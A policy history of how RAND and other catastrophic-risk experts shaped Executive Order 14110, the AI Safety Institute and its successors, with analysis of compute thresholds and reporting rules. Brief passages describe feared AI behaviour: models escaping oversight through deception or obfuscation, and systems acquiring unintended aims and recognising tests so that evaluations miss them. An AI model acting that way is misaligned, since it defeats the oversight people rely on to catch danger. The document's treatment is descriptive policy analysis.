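# Catastrophic-risk experts inside the US federal government, from Executive Order 14110 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

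## The experts, the order and the institute in outline

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long directive that assigned work on artificial intelligence (AI) to agencies across the US government. In November the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small office for testing AI models and writing guidance on their safety. Some researchers who study how AI could cause harm on a mass scale advised on the order's text, and some took posts at the institute. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. The institute continued to operate, though its name and mission statement have changed, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

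The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The latest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the new label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about the technology.

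### The experts and what they feared

A catastrophic-risk expert is a researcher or adviser whose work centers on the risk that AI will cause mass harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Such experts do not necessarily belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, although part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic risks and the two groups overlap. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the main funder of work on catastrophic AI risk in these years.

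Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, is one of the clearest examples of a catastrophic-risk expert in the federal government. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.) There he pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project to test companies' most advanced models from the outside, which is now part of a separate organization called METR. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives this background and describes his job as designing and running tests for "capabilities of national security concern".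 Most of the colleagues in the same announcement came from quite different fields, including a Stanford political scientist and a manager from the department's economic development arm, so catastrophic-risk experts made up only part of the institute's staff.

Biden's order contains a compact list of the harms that worried people like Christiano. It sits in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable AI model that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The Federal Register printed the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the definition there has three examples:

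- A model could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- A model could find and exploit software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets.
- A model could escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block access to its dangerous capabilities. This makes sense if the concern is what the model can do at all, because users sometimes get around safeguards and anyone who steals the model can remove them.

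Loss of control, unlike weapons and hacking, does not require a person who means harm. The worry is that developers train a system to score well on some measure, that the system picks up aims nobody intended, and that tests give no warning because the system can tell them from real use. This was the most speculative of the fears in 2023, and it has had the least secure place in government since. On the web page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office promises to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

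Other researchers concentrated on bias, privacy and jobs, which take up far more of the order's opening statement of policy. Biden wrote there about employers using AI to watch workers or worsen their jobs, discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, fraud against consumers, and the ease with which AI can extract and link sensitive facts about people. The wording in the Federal Register reflects a difference between the two fields, since these researchers mainly study harms that have already occurred, while catastrophic-risk experts mainly study harms that could occur. Biden wrote of discrimination that "we have seen what happens", whereas the definition of a dual-use foundation model also covers models that "could be easily modified" to do dangerous things.

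A researcher on bias can point to a hiring tool and the applicants it rejected. A catastrophic-risk expert usually has to argue from tests of what a model can do, plus an account of what would follow if someone misused it or people lost control of it. The two therefore want different things from government. Bias researchers want audits of particular systems in the setting where people use them, and enforcement of existing civil rights and consumer law. Model size hardly matters for this work, since a small and simple model can discriminate. Catastrophic-risk experts focus on the largest general-purpose models and want them tested before release. They also want developers to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall them after a theft or leak.

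Much of the disagreement is about how much a government should spend on a harm that has not happened yet. If officials wait for evidence from an actual catastrophe, it will come too late to help, but acting earlier could tie up scarce staff on a scenario that never happens while known harms continue. The fields overlap, though. The order's definition of "red-teaming", meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, covers discriminatory outputs as well as unforeseen behavior and misuse, and in principle the same testers could look for all of them.

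### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually addressed to executive branch agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress. A president cannot use an order to spend more money than Congress has appropriated.

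Richards describes how an executive order is usually written. An official writes a first draft, sometimes at the president's request and sometimes because an agency wants a policy that will bind other agencies too. The Office of Management and Budget, in the president's executive office, circulates the draft to interested agencies, which argue over the wording, commonly through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers then check that the order is legal. The president seldom takes a direct part before deciding whether to sign, and presidents have skipped steps without legal consequence. In practice, an order's content depends a good deal on a fairly small number of officials and the people whose advice they take.

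A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can break such a cycle by writing a policy into statute. An order can also fail to achieve its aim while it is in force. In his first week in office, Obama ordered steps toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, but it was still open in 2024.

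Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, along with other Biden directives, with Executive Order 14148. Such a revocation cancels instructions but does not withdraw published reports or, by itself, close an office that has another legal basis, which is partly why the institute could survive it.

### NIST, and why it cannot regulate

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was founded in 1901 and called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. NIST is the country's measurement institute and a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Standards System*. *NIST*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, says the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards.

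This is because a federal agency can bind private companies only where Congress has given it that power, as Congress did when it let the Food and Drug Administration keep unsafe medicines off the market. Congress charged NIST with measurement and with coordinating the government's technical standards with those of the private sector. NIST can therefore publish a test for dangerous capabilities and invite a company to submit a model, but it cannot fine a company that declines or hold back the company's product.

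NIST guidance can still become binding if someone with more power adopts it, and Biden's order set out one way for this to happen. NIST had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for the operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials were then to coordinate other agencies' steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

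Putting a safety office inside NIST created some tension. The agency's official mission, quoted in a House Science Committee budget paper (2026), begins with promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. NIST's current description of the center fits that mission, presenting the center as industry's primary contact in government for testing, working through voluntary agreements and standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary on the center under its earlier name, credited it with the right expertise but found it short of money, authority and influence.

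### Advisory boards and other ways in

Outsiders can also advise the government without joining it. Federal advisory committees, which may be called boards, councils or task forces, bring in people from companies, universities and elsewhere to make recommendations. Agencies reported 1,021 of these committees in fiscal year 2023 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, including 264 at the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The act calls for a fair balance of viewpoints and for public access to meetings and records, though Congress can exempt a committee from some or all of this. Federal officials make the final decision on a committee's recommendations. Committees may not create policy or issue regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory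 Committee in the Executive Branch*.

Biden's order called for one such body, the AI Safety and Security Board, to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure. Its members could advise the secretary but had no vote on what the department did.

NIST had a separate channel to outside organizations, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members signed research agreements with the agency. Individual experts could enter government on an IPA assignment, a temporary federal post under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, while remaining employed by a university or nonprofit. AI companies could agree to pre-deployment testing, in which the government tests a model before its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements with NIST, under which it would receive their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's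 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Experts as an epistemic community

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy aim. They gain influence under uncertainty, when officials who do not understand a technical problem ask for advice and hand over responsibility, and that influence lasts longer if they gain power inside the bureaucracy. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in creating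 the shared idea of nuclear arms control. Its theories shaped leaders' expectations when there was no nuclear war to learn from, and the parallel with AI catastrophe is fairly close. Haas did not think expertise was enough by itself. One study in the collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, suggested that expert agreement prevailed only in areas away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that later research had applied the concept too narrowly, mostly to groups of scientists, and AI policy also draws on lawyers and former officials. Catastrophic-risk experts seem to fit Haas's definition in their causal beliefs and policy aims, but whether they have agreed standards of evidence is more doubtful. To detect influence, Haas and his contributors compared what policymakers believed and did over time, and compared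 countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The change of president in January 2025 allows a similar comparison over time, because the people in charge changed abruptly while the technology kept developing.

### Timeline

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST.
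- April 2024: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo names Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety.
- April 2024: The Department of Homeland Security announces the members of its AI Safety and Security Board.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the institute.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
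- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks AI developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review.
- July 2026: Chris Fall resigns as the center's director after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman becomes acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).
- November 8, 2026: ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries the news that the center's staff are reporting to the White House.
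- November 24, 2026: The center, now CAISSI, requests public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

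## How outside experts shaped the text of Executive Order 14110

### The White House drafters

Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Reed in charge of the administration's AI strategy, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile published the week of the signing. Reed had spent decades on domestic policy, including welfare reform under Bill Clinton and a California privacy law in 2018. His anger at what social media had done to children and politics led him to AI. Voice cloning was the threat that kept him up at night. He also worried about homemade bioweapons, but told the magazine that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do."

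Reed chaired a meeting on AI in the Roosevelt Room, scheduled three times a week. The regulars included Lael Brainard, who ran the National Economic Council, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Their staffs disagreed about what the order should do. Security officials were preoccupied with Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that strict American rules would inspire stricter ones abroad and stifle American companies.

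Prabhakar had helped to start the effort. In March 2023 she carried a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden ChatGPT, according to *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024). The executive order later gave her office one of its main biosecurity jobs, writing a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, was the White House's special adviser on AI by the time of the order. Jason Matheny, then at the White House, had hired him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, the research organization whose staff later advised on the order. The article describes Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports to China but does not tie him to any passage of the order. Buchanan told the Examiner that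 he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff."

The White House consulted widely. In the spring Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that Reed had helped set up. They warned him that AI tools would soon be able to find security flaws in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. In May the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic came to the White House, where officials gave them a month to propose rules for their own industry. In June Biden heard from civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel.

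Biden took a larger part in drafting the order than presidents usually do, if his staff's account is right. According to Richards, presidents seldom get directly involved before the decision to sign. But a White House official told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that Biden was involved throughout the drafting. On October 26, four days before the signing, he went through the order with aides in the Oval Office for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, according to Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*.

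### What RAND supplied

RAND, a nonprofit that runs four federally funded research centers on national and homeland security, routinely advises officials. In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND researchers had been a key influence on what the order required of AI companies. Within days, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relayed his reporting that Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, were well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. It also relayed his reporting that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, on top of an earlier $5.5 million.

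Bordelon's most specific claim was that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the report this way in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before the signing, that RAND was helping with the drafting. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play it down.

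Another spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico more generally that RAND does research and then shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The article also says that RAND's work extended to "drafting the final documents", but neither Hiday's words nor Cruz's summary of Politico supports that claim, so it is best set aside.

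In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, published in September 2025, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. This account may be compatible with the earlier reports. Matheny could have told people that RAND was helping without doing any of the work himself, and a researcher's "initial recommendations" could easily take the form of draft language. The remaining dispute is over how much text RAND sent and how much of it survived. If officials asked for help, RAND's influence depended on people in the White House who already wanted rules of roughly this kind but lacked the technical detail.

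Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the center was directly involved in the order or aware of it. Nevo, Matheny, Alstott and two others wrote a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft. Nevo said this work had not affected the order's security rules, though he thought the center might have influenced other parts indirectly.

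### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before the signing. He had previously held posts at OSTP and the National Security Council, two of the bodies represented in Reed's meetings. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he argued that existing AI models could help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, and that further progress would eventually let one person kill millions. He cited no study for these claims. He proposed oversight of AI models at each stage, from chips to training to release, and controls on companies that make DNA to order.

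Cruz wrote in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the resulting recommendations. His footnote cites the hearing and the entire order but doesn't match each recommendation to a provision. The table matches them using the order's text in the Federal Register. "Adopted" means that the order contains substantially the same duty, and "weakened" means that it covers the same subject but imposes a smaller duty. The figure of 10^26 operations refers to the amount of computation used to train a model.

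| Alstott's recommendation | Sections 4.2 and 4.4 of the order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make owners of very large computing clusters (for example, above 10,000 advanced AI chips) report them, secure them, and check who uses them for big training runs | Owners report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposes rules about foreign customers of cloud companies | Reporting adopted, customer checks weakened, security absent |
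| Make developers protect models above 10^26 operations against theft and leaks | Developers above 10^26 operations tell the government what protections they have | Weakened |
| Put such models through independent assessment, with the possibility of holding a release | Developers send the government results of safety tests | Testing weakened, independent assessment and holds absent |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety and security problems | Nothing | Absent |
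| Require sellers of gene-synthesis services and devices to know their customers | A federal framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Weakened |
| Require screening of synthesized genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no length | Weakened |

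Of Alstott's proposals, the order most closely followed the one for reporting clusters, although it measures a cluster by its computing speed and Alstott counted chips. It adopted his customer checks in a much narrower form. Alstott wanted them for anyone running a very large computation, but Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report only foreign customers who trained large models.

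Alstott asked for developers to secure their models, but the order only required them to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital protections were in place. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

The order weakened the third recommendation the most. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. He wanted risk assessments before training, tests at regular intervals during it, and a rigorous review before release, after which an unsafe model could be held until its developer fixed the problem. Section 4.2 instead required developers to report how their models did in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. Until NIST wrote that guidance, developers had to describe any tests they had already run on subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and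 self-replication. The order gave nobody in government the power to stop a release. Section 4.4 did direct the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend rules that might include required safety evaluations, so Alstott's idea could still be adopted later.

A safe harbor protects a company from being harmed by its own disclosure of a problem. Without one, a developer that finds an alarming capability in its model has good reason not to tell others, especially competitors. Section 4 of the order has companies report to the government, but it includes no such protection and no channel for sharing problems across the industry.

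The two gene-synthesis recommendations come closest to a middle case. Alstott wanted legal requirements, including for makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories synthesize their own DNA. Biden instead told OSTP to write a framework to "encourage" screening of customers and sequences, and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require recipients to buy from sellers that follow it. This gives sellers a fairly strong incentive to comply if they have many academic customers, but a weak one otherwise. The order's technical provisions went further than Alstott's testimony. They directed NIST to work with industry on screening specifications and ways to manage databases of dangerous sequences, and the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening and report every year.

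So Cruz's claim holds for five of the six recommendations if "captures" means that the order addresses their subjects. If it means that the order contains what Alstott asked for, the claim is mostly wrong, because the order adopted only one recommendation, the reporting of clusters, roughly in full.

Legal limits probably explain part of the difference. Alstott was addressing senators, who could vote to create a licensing power. Biden could use only powers he already had, and for the reporting duties in section 4.2 he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defense. Holding back a company's product would have required much firmer legal authority. The comparison therefore doesn't show which ideas White House officials rejected and which they liked but could not lawfully order.

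Matheny's earlier testimony to a House committee, on June 22, 2023, matches section 4.2 more closely than Alstott's does. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed that companies report their large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, essentially the same three things that section 4.2 covers. He also gave the threshold of 10^26 operations, four months before the order used it. Alstott acknowledged in a footnote that his statement built on Matheny's testimony. Matheny therefore wrote the closest published precursor of section 4.2, although RAND says he had no part in the drafting. His testimony could still have influenced the text, since White House staff and his own colleagues at RAND could read it.

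### What a match of texts can and cannot prove

Two documents can share an idea because one author took it from the other, because both took it from someone else, or because the idea was common at the time. The transcript of the September hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that some of these ideas were already common. Before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney listed several proposals he had already heard, including having experts test models before release and tracking powerful chips. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the session, wanted Congress eventually to restrict all AI hardware to fundamentally safe systems, which goes beyond anything RAND proposed. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, also warned at the hearing about the falling cost of making pathogens.

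RAND had raised some of these ideas six months before that hearing, though. On March 8, 2023, Matheny suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also asked for more investment in biosecurity because AI might help design pathogens worse than natural ones. The March proposals included no numbers, but by June Matheny had a threshold for each item, and by September Alstott had added the gene-synthesis rules and the holds on release. Romney may have picked up the idea of tracking chips from RAND, directly or through others, in which case its appearance in the hearing is evidence for RAND's influence rather than against it.

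The figure of 10^26 operations is the most specific detail that the testimony and the order share, so it is better evidence of influence than the subjects they have in common. But Alstott described it as several times larger than any system then in existence, and anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models could have chosen it independently.

The basic approach of the rule on cloud customers, including the limit to foreign customers, came from an existing policy that had nothing to do with AI catastrophe, although the rule resembles a weaker version of RAND's proposal. Section 4.2 cites Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, to deal with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden's order takes its definitions of cloud products and foreign persons from that earlier order. RAND may well have suggested extending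 the rule to AI training, but a similarity between a proposal and the order's text is not enough to show that the proposal was the source.

The method can also miss influence. Section 4.2 sets a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it defines a cluster partly by the speed of the network inside the data center. Neither detail appears in the RAND testimony. Someone with technical knowledge supplied them, and that person could as easily have been a RAND researcher working on a private draft as a government scientist.

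Comparing dated copies of RAND's drafts with successive White House versions would settle most questions about RAND's influence on the text. Cruz asked for a detailed explanation of RAND's role by September 27, 2024, along with the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order before its publication. RAND acknowledges contributing to the order, and Politico reported that the work was on section 4, so it is safe to conclude from the public evidence that RAND staff contributed to that section. They probably supplied much of the detail on clusters and thresholds. It is much harder to say whether the White House would have written something similar without them.

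Cruz's letter is less reliable on other points. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023. He also presented the order as a plan to control speech, and he presented RAND as a partner in that plan because of its earlier research on disinformation. But the provisions that most resemble RAND's testimony deal with data centers, stolen models and DNA orders, and have very little to do with Americans' speech online.

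### Other hands in the text

The strongest alternative explanation for the rules on testing and model security is that they came from the AI companies. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments that Reed's office had worked out with the companies, including a promise to let third parties test models before release. Nevo pointed out that the commitments also covered protection of model weights, months before his RAND report appeared. Boak and O'Brien described the order as building on these commitments. But the commitments can hardly explain the gene-synthesis rules or the duties on anyone who owns a large computing cluster.

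The companies' influence is also difficult to separate from the experts'. Matheny had recommended tests before deployment and protection against theft a month before the companies promised them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that securing the weights of the company's model was his first priority, and in August 2023 he spoke at a forum on information security and existential risk that had effective altruist funding. The White House could therefore encounter the same concerns in a promise from Anthropic as in a memo from RAND.

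Civil rights and labor groups pressed for other priorities. Late that summer, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Politico Magazine that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias. The American Civil Liberties Union also met with White House officials. These groups had sympathetic listeners. Alondra Nelson, who had led OSTP earlier in the administration, described Reed as particularly committed to keeping AI from worsening discrimination. Under his guidance, she had worked on the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's order cites by name. After the signing, Givens said her organization was "thrilled" and mentioned the order's instruction to the housing secretary to look into AI screening that could break housing law.

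If influence is measured by what appears in the order's text, as Cruz measured RAND's, civil rights advocates did at least as well as RAND. They got a statement of principle on equity and civil rights, a reference to their favored document and specific tasks for agencies, but they did not get everything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped write AI principles for the administration, told Boak and O'Brien that police and border uses of AI remained one of the hardest problems inside the government.

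Barack Obama's part is the least certain. Aides told Landers and Barr that, after a lunch with Biden in June 2023, Obama spoke with AI executives, advocates and researchers, and raised both national security and discrimination with the companies. He also stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan about the order and helped lay the groundwork for the companies' commitments, according to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze. Most of this comes from Obama's and Biden's aides, who had good reason to describe his help generously, and none of it links him to a particular provision. His access to chief executives may have mattered more than any influence on the text.

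National security staff influenced the text more clearly. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on security recommendations and received many of the tasks in section 4. The section also calls for a separate memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, developed through a process that Sullivan and Reed would oversee. These officials were already worried about hackers and China without prompting from outside experts. Catastrophic-risk experts wanted many of the same things they did, such as information on who was training powerful models and where, which probably made RAND's proposals easier to accept.

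Biden himself worried mostly about deception. Aides had shown him fake images of himself and his dog, fake videos, and software that could clone a voice. He made labeling AI-generated content a priority as a result, and section 4.5 of the order, on watermarks and detection, covers it at length. He encountered the idea of runaway AI at least once, at Camp David, when he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who was there, said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. But Biden had ordered work on AI months before, and nothing in the executive order depends on the film.

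### The rest of the order

Catastrophic risk takes up a small part of the order. Only the first of its eight guiding principles is mainly about safety and security. The others cover competition and innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The order runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, and section 4 fills about a quarter of them. Sections 4.2 and 4.4, the parts that resemble RAND's testimony, make up roughly an eighth of the order.

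Even section 4 includes much that a catastrophic-risk expert would regard as a side issue. It calls for a Treasury report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and for work on labeling official government content so that the public can trust it. Section 5 opens with immigration. Biden told the State Department to speed up visas for AI researchers and asked for changes that would make it easier for foreign specialists and startup founders to stay in the country.

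Politico's reporters thought the breadth was deliberate and suggested that the White House was trying to "paper over" tension between rival groups in AI policy, including some with influence among Democrats, in a passage reprinted by Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023). Reed thought he did not have to choose between present and future harms, and said his job was "to lose sleep over both." An order that gives each group its own sections makes it easier to avoid choosing, because the hardest choices are about money and staff, and an executive order cannot appropriate either. The order did not accommodate critics who disliked the whole approach. Rob Atkinson, who ran the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and had once worked alongside Reed, said the country was in "a tech panic cycle" and that the White House should be calming it.

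Page counts understate the importance of section 4.2, however. Most of the order told federal agencies to write reports, issue guidance or consider new rules. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from private AI developers. An administration official told reporters that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines. This was nearly right, but the Labor Department had only 45 days to ask the public which technical occupations were short of workers.

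## What the order required of AI developers, and how far it was carried out

The Commerce Department's 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers ran out on January 28, 2024.

### The reporting duty

A company had to report if it was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. Under the text in the Federal Register, it owed the government three sorts of information "on an ongoing basis":

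- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats"
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

Nothing in section 4.2 obliged a company to run a test, so a developer that had tested nothing could truthfully report nothing.

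The duty to report computing clusters was broader, applying to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, including a cloud provider or university with no large model of its own.

The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports and surveys industries important to defense. The legal power to require them came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Matheny had recommended for this purpose in a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose information about future large models.

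For the rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. The dispute over the Defense Production Act therefore didn't affect these rules. They would also have required cloud companies to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

### What the thresholds meant in practice

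Whether a model meets the definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what it can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. A developer can, however, calculate in advance how much computation the training will take. Biden therefore set interim thresholds in those terms, which applied until the Commerce Department replaced them:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations in training
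- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked at over 100 gigabits per second

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once per parameter to make a prediction, which is two operations, and it needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would therefore just cross the main threshold:

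6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which by the same formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. To become subject to the rule, a company would have had to train a model roughly two and a half times as large on slightly more text.

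The biology threshold fits less well with the rest of the order. A model with 5 billion parameters crosses it after about 3.3 trillion tokens, but the definition of a dual-use foundation model requires "at least tens of billions of parameters." *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, pointed out that the thresholds apply to "any model" while the required disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models. The firm reasoned that any model above a threshold would necessarily meet the definition. This is reasonable for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but a small biology model could easily be an exception.

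The cluster threshold takes more work to translate into chips. Morrison Foerster cited a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models. At that speed, 10^20 operations per second requires about 50,500 chips. But the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and developers rarely use it in training. Without sparsity the H100 is half as fast, and the count rises to about 101,000. (These speeds are for 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and since Biden didn't specify a format, a strict reader could halve both counts.)

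The order's threshold was about five or ten times higher than the 10,000 chips Alstott had suggested as an example. If training uses a plausible 40 percent of a cluster's theoretical speed, 101,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 would take nearly ten months. The smaller cluster would need about two months to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. With RAND's threshold, the government would have learned who could match the best models of 2023. Biden's was aimed at those who could quickly build the next generation.

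### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had just described the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Industry lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were already attacking the use of emergency powers, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), while the administration argued that the national security threat from AI justified it.

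By October 2024, companies had told the department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024). The White House did not say how many companies had reported or which models the results covered. BIS treated the reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot check how complete they were.

The order asked for information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to any follow-up. A company that stopped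 all reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

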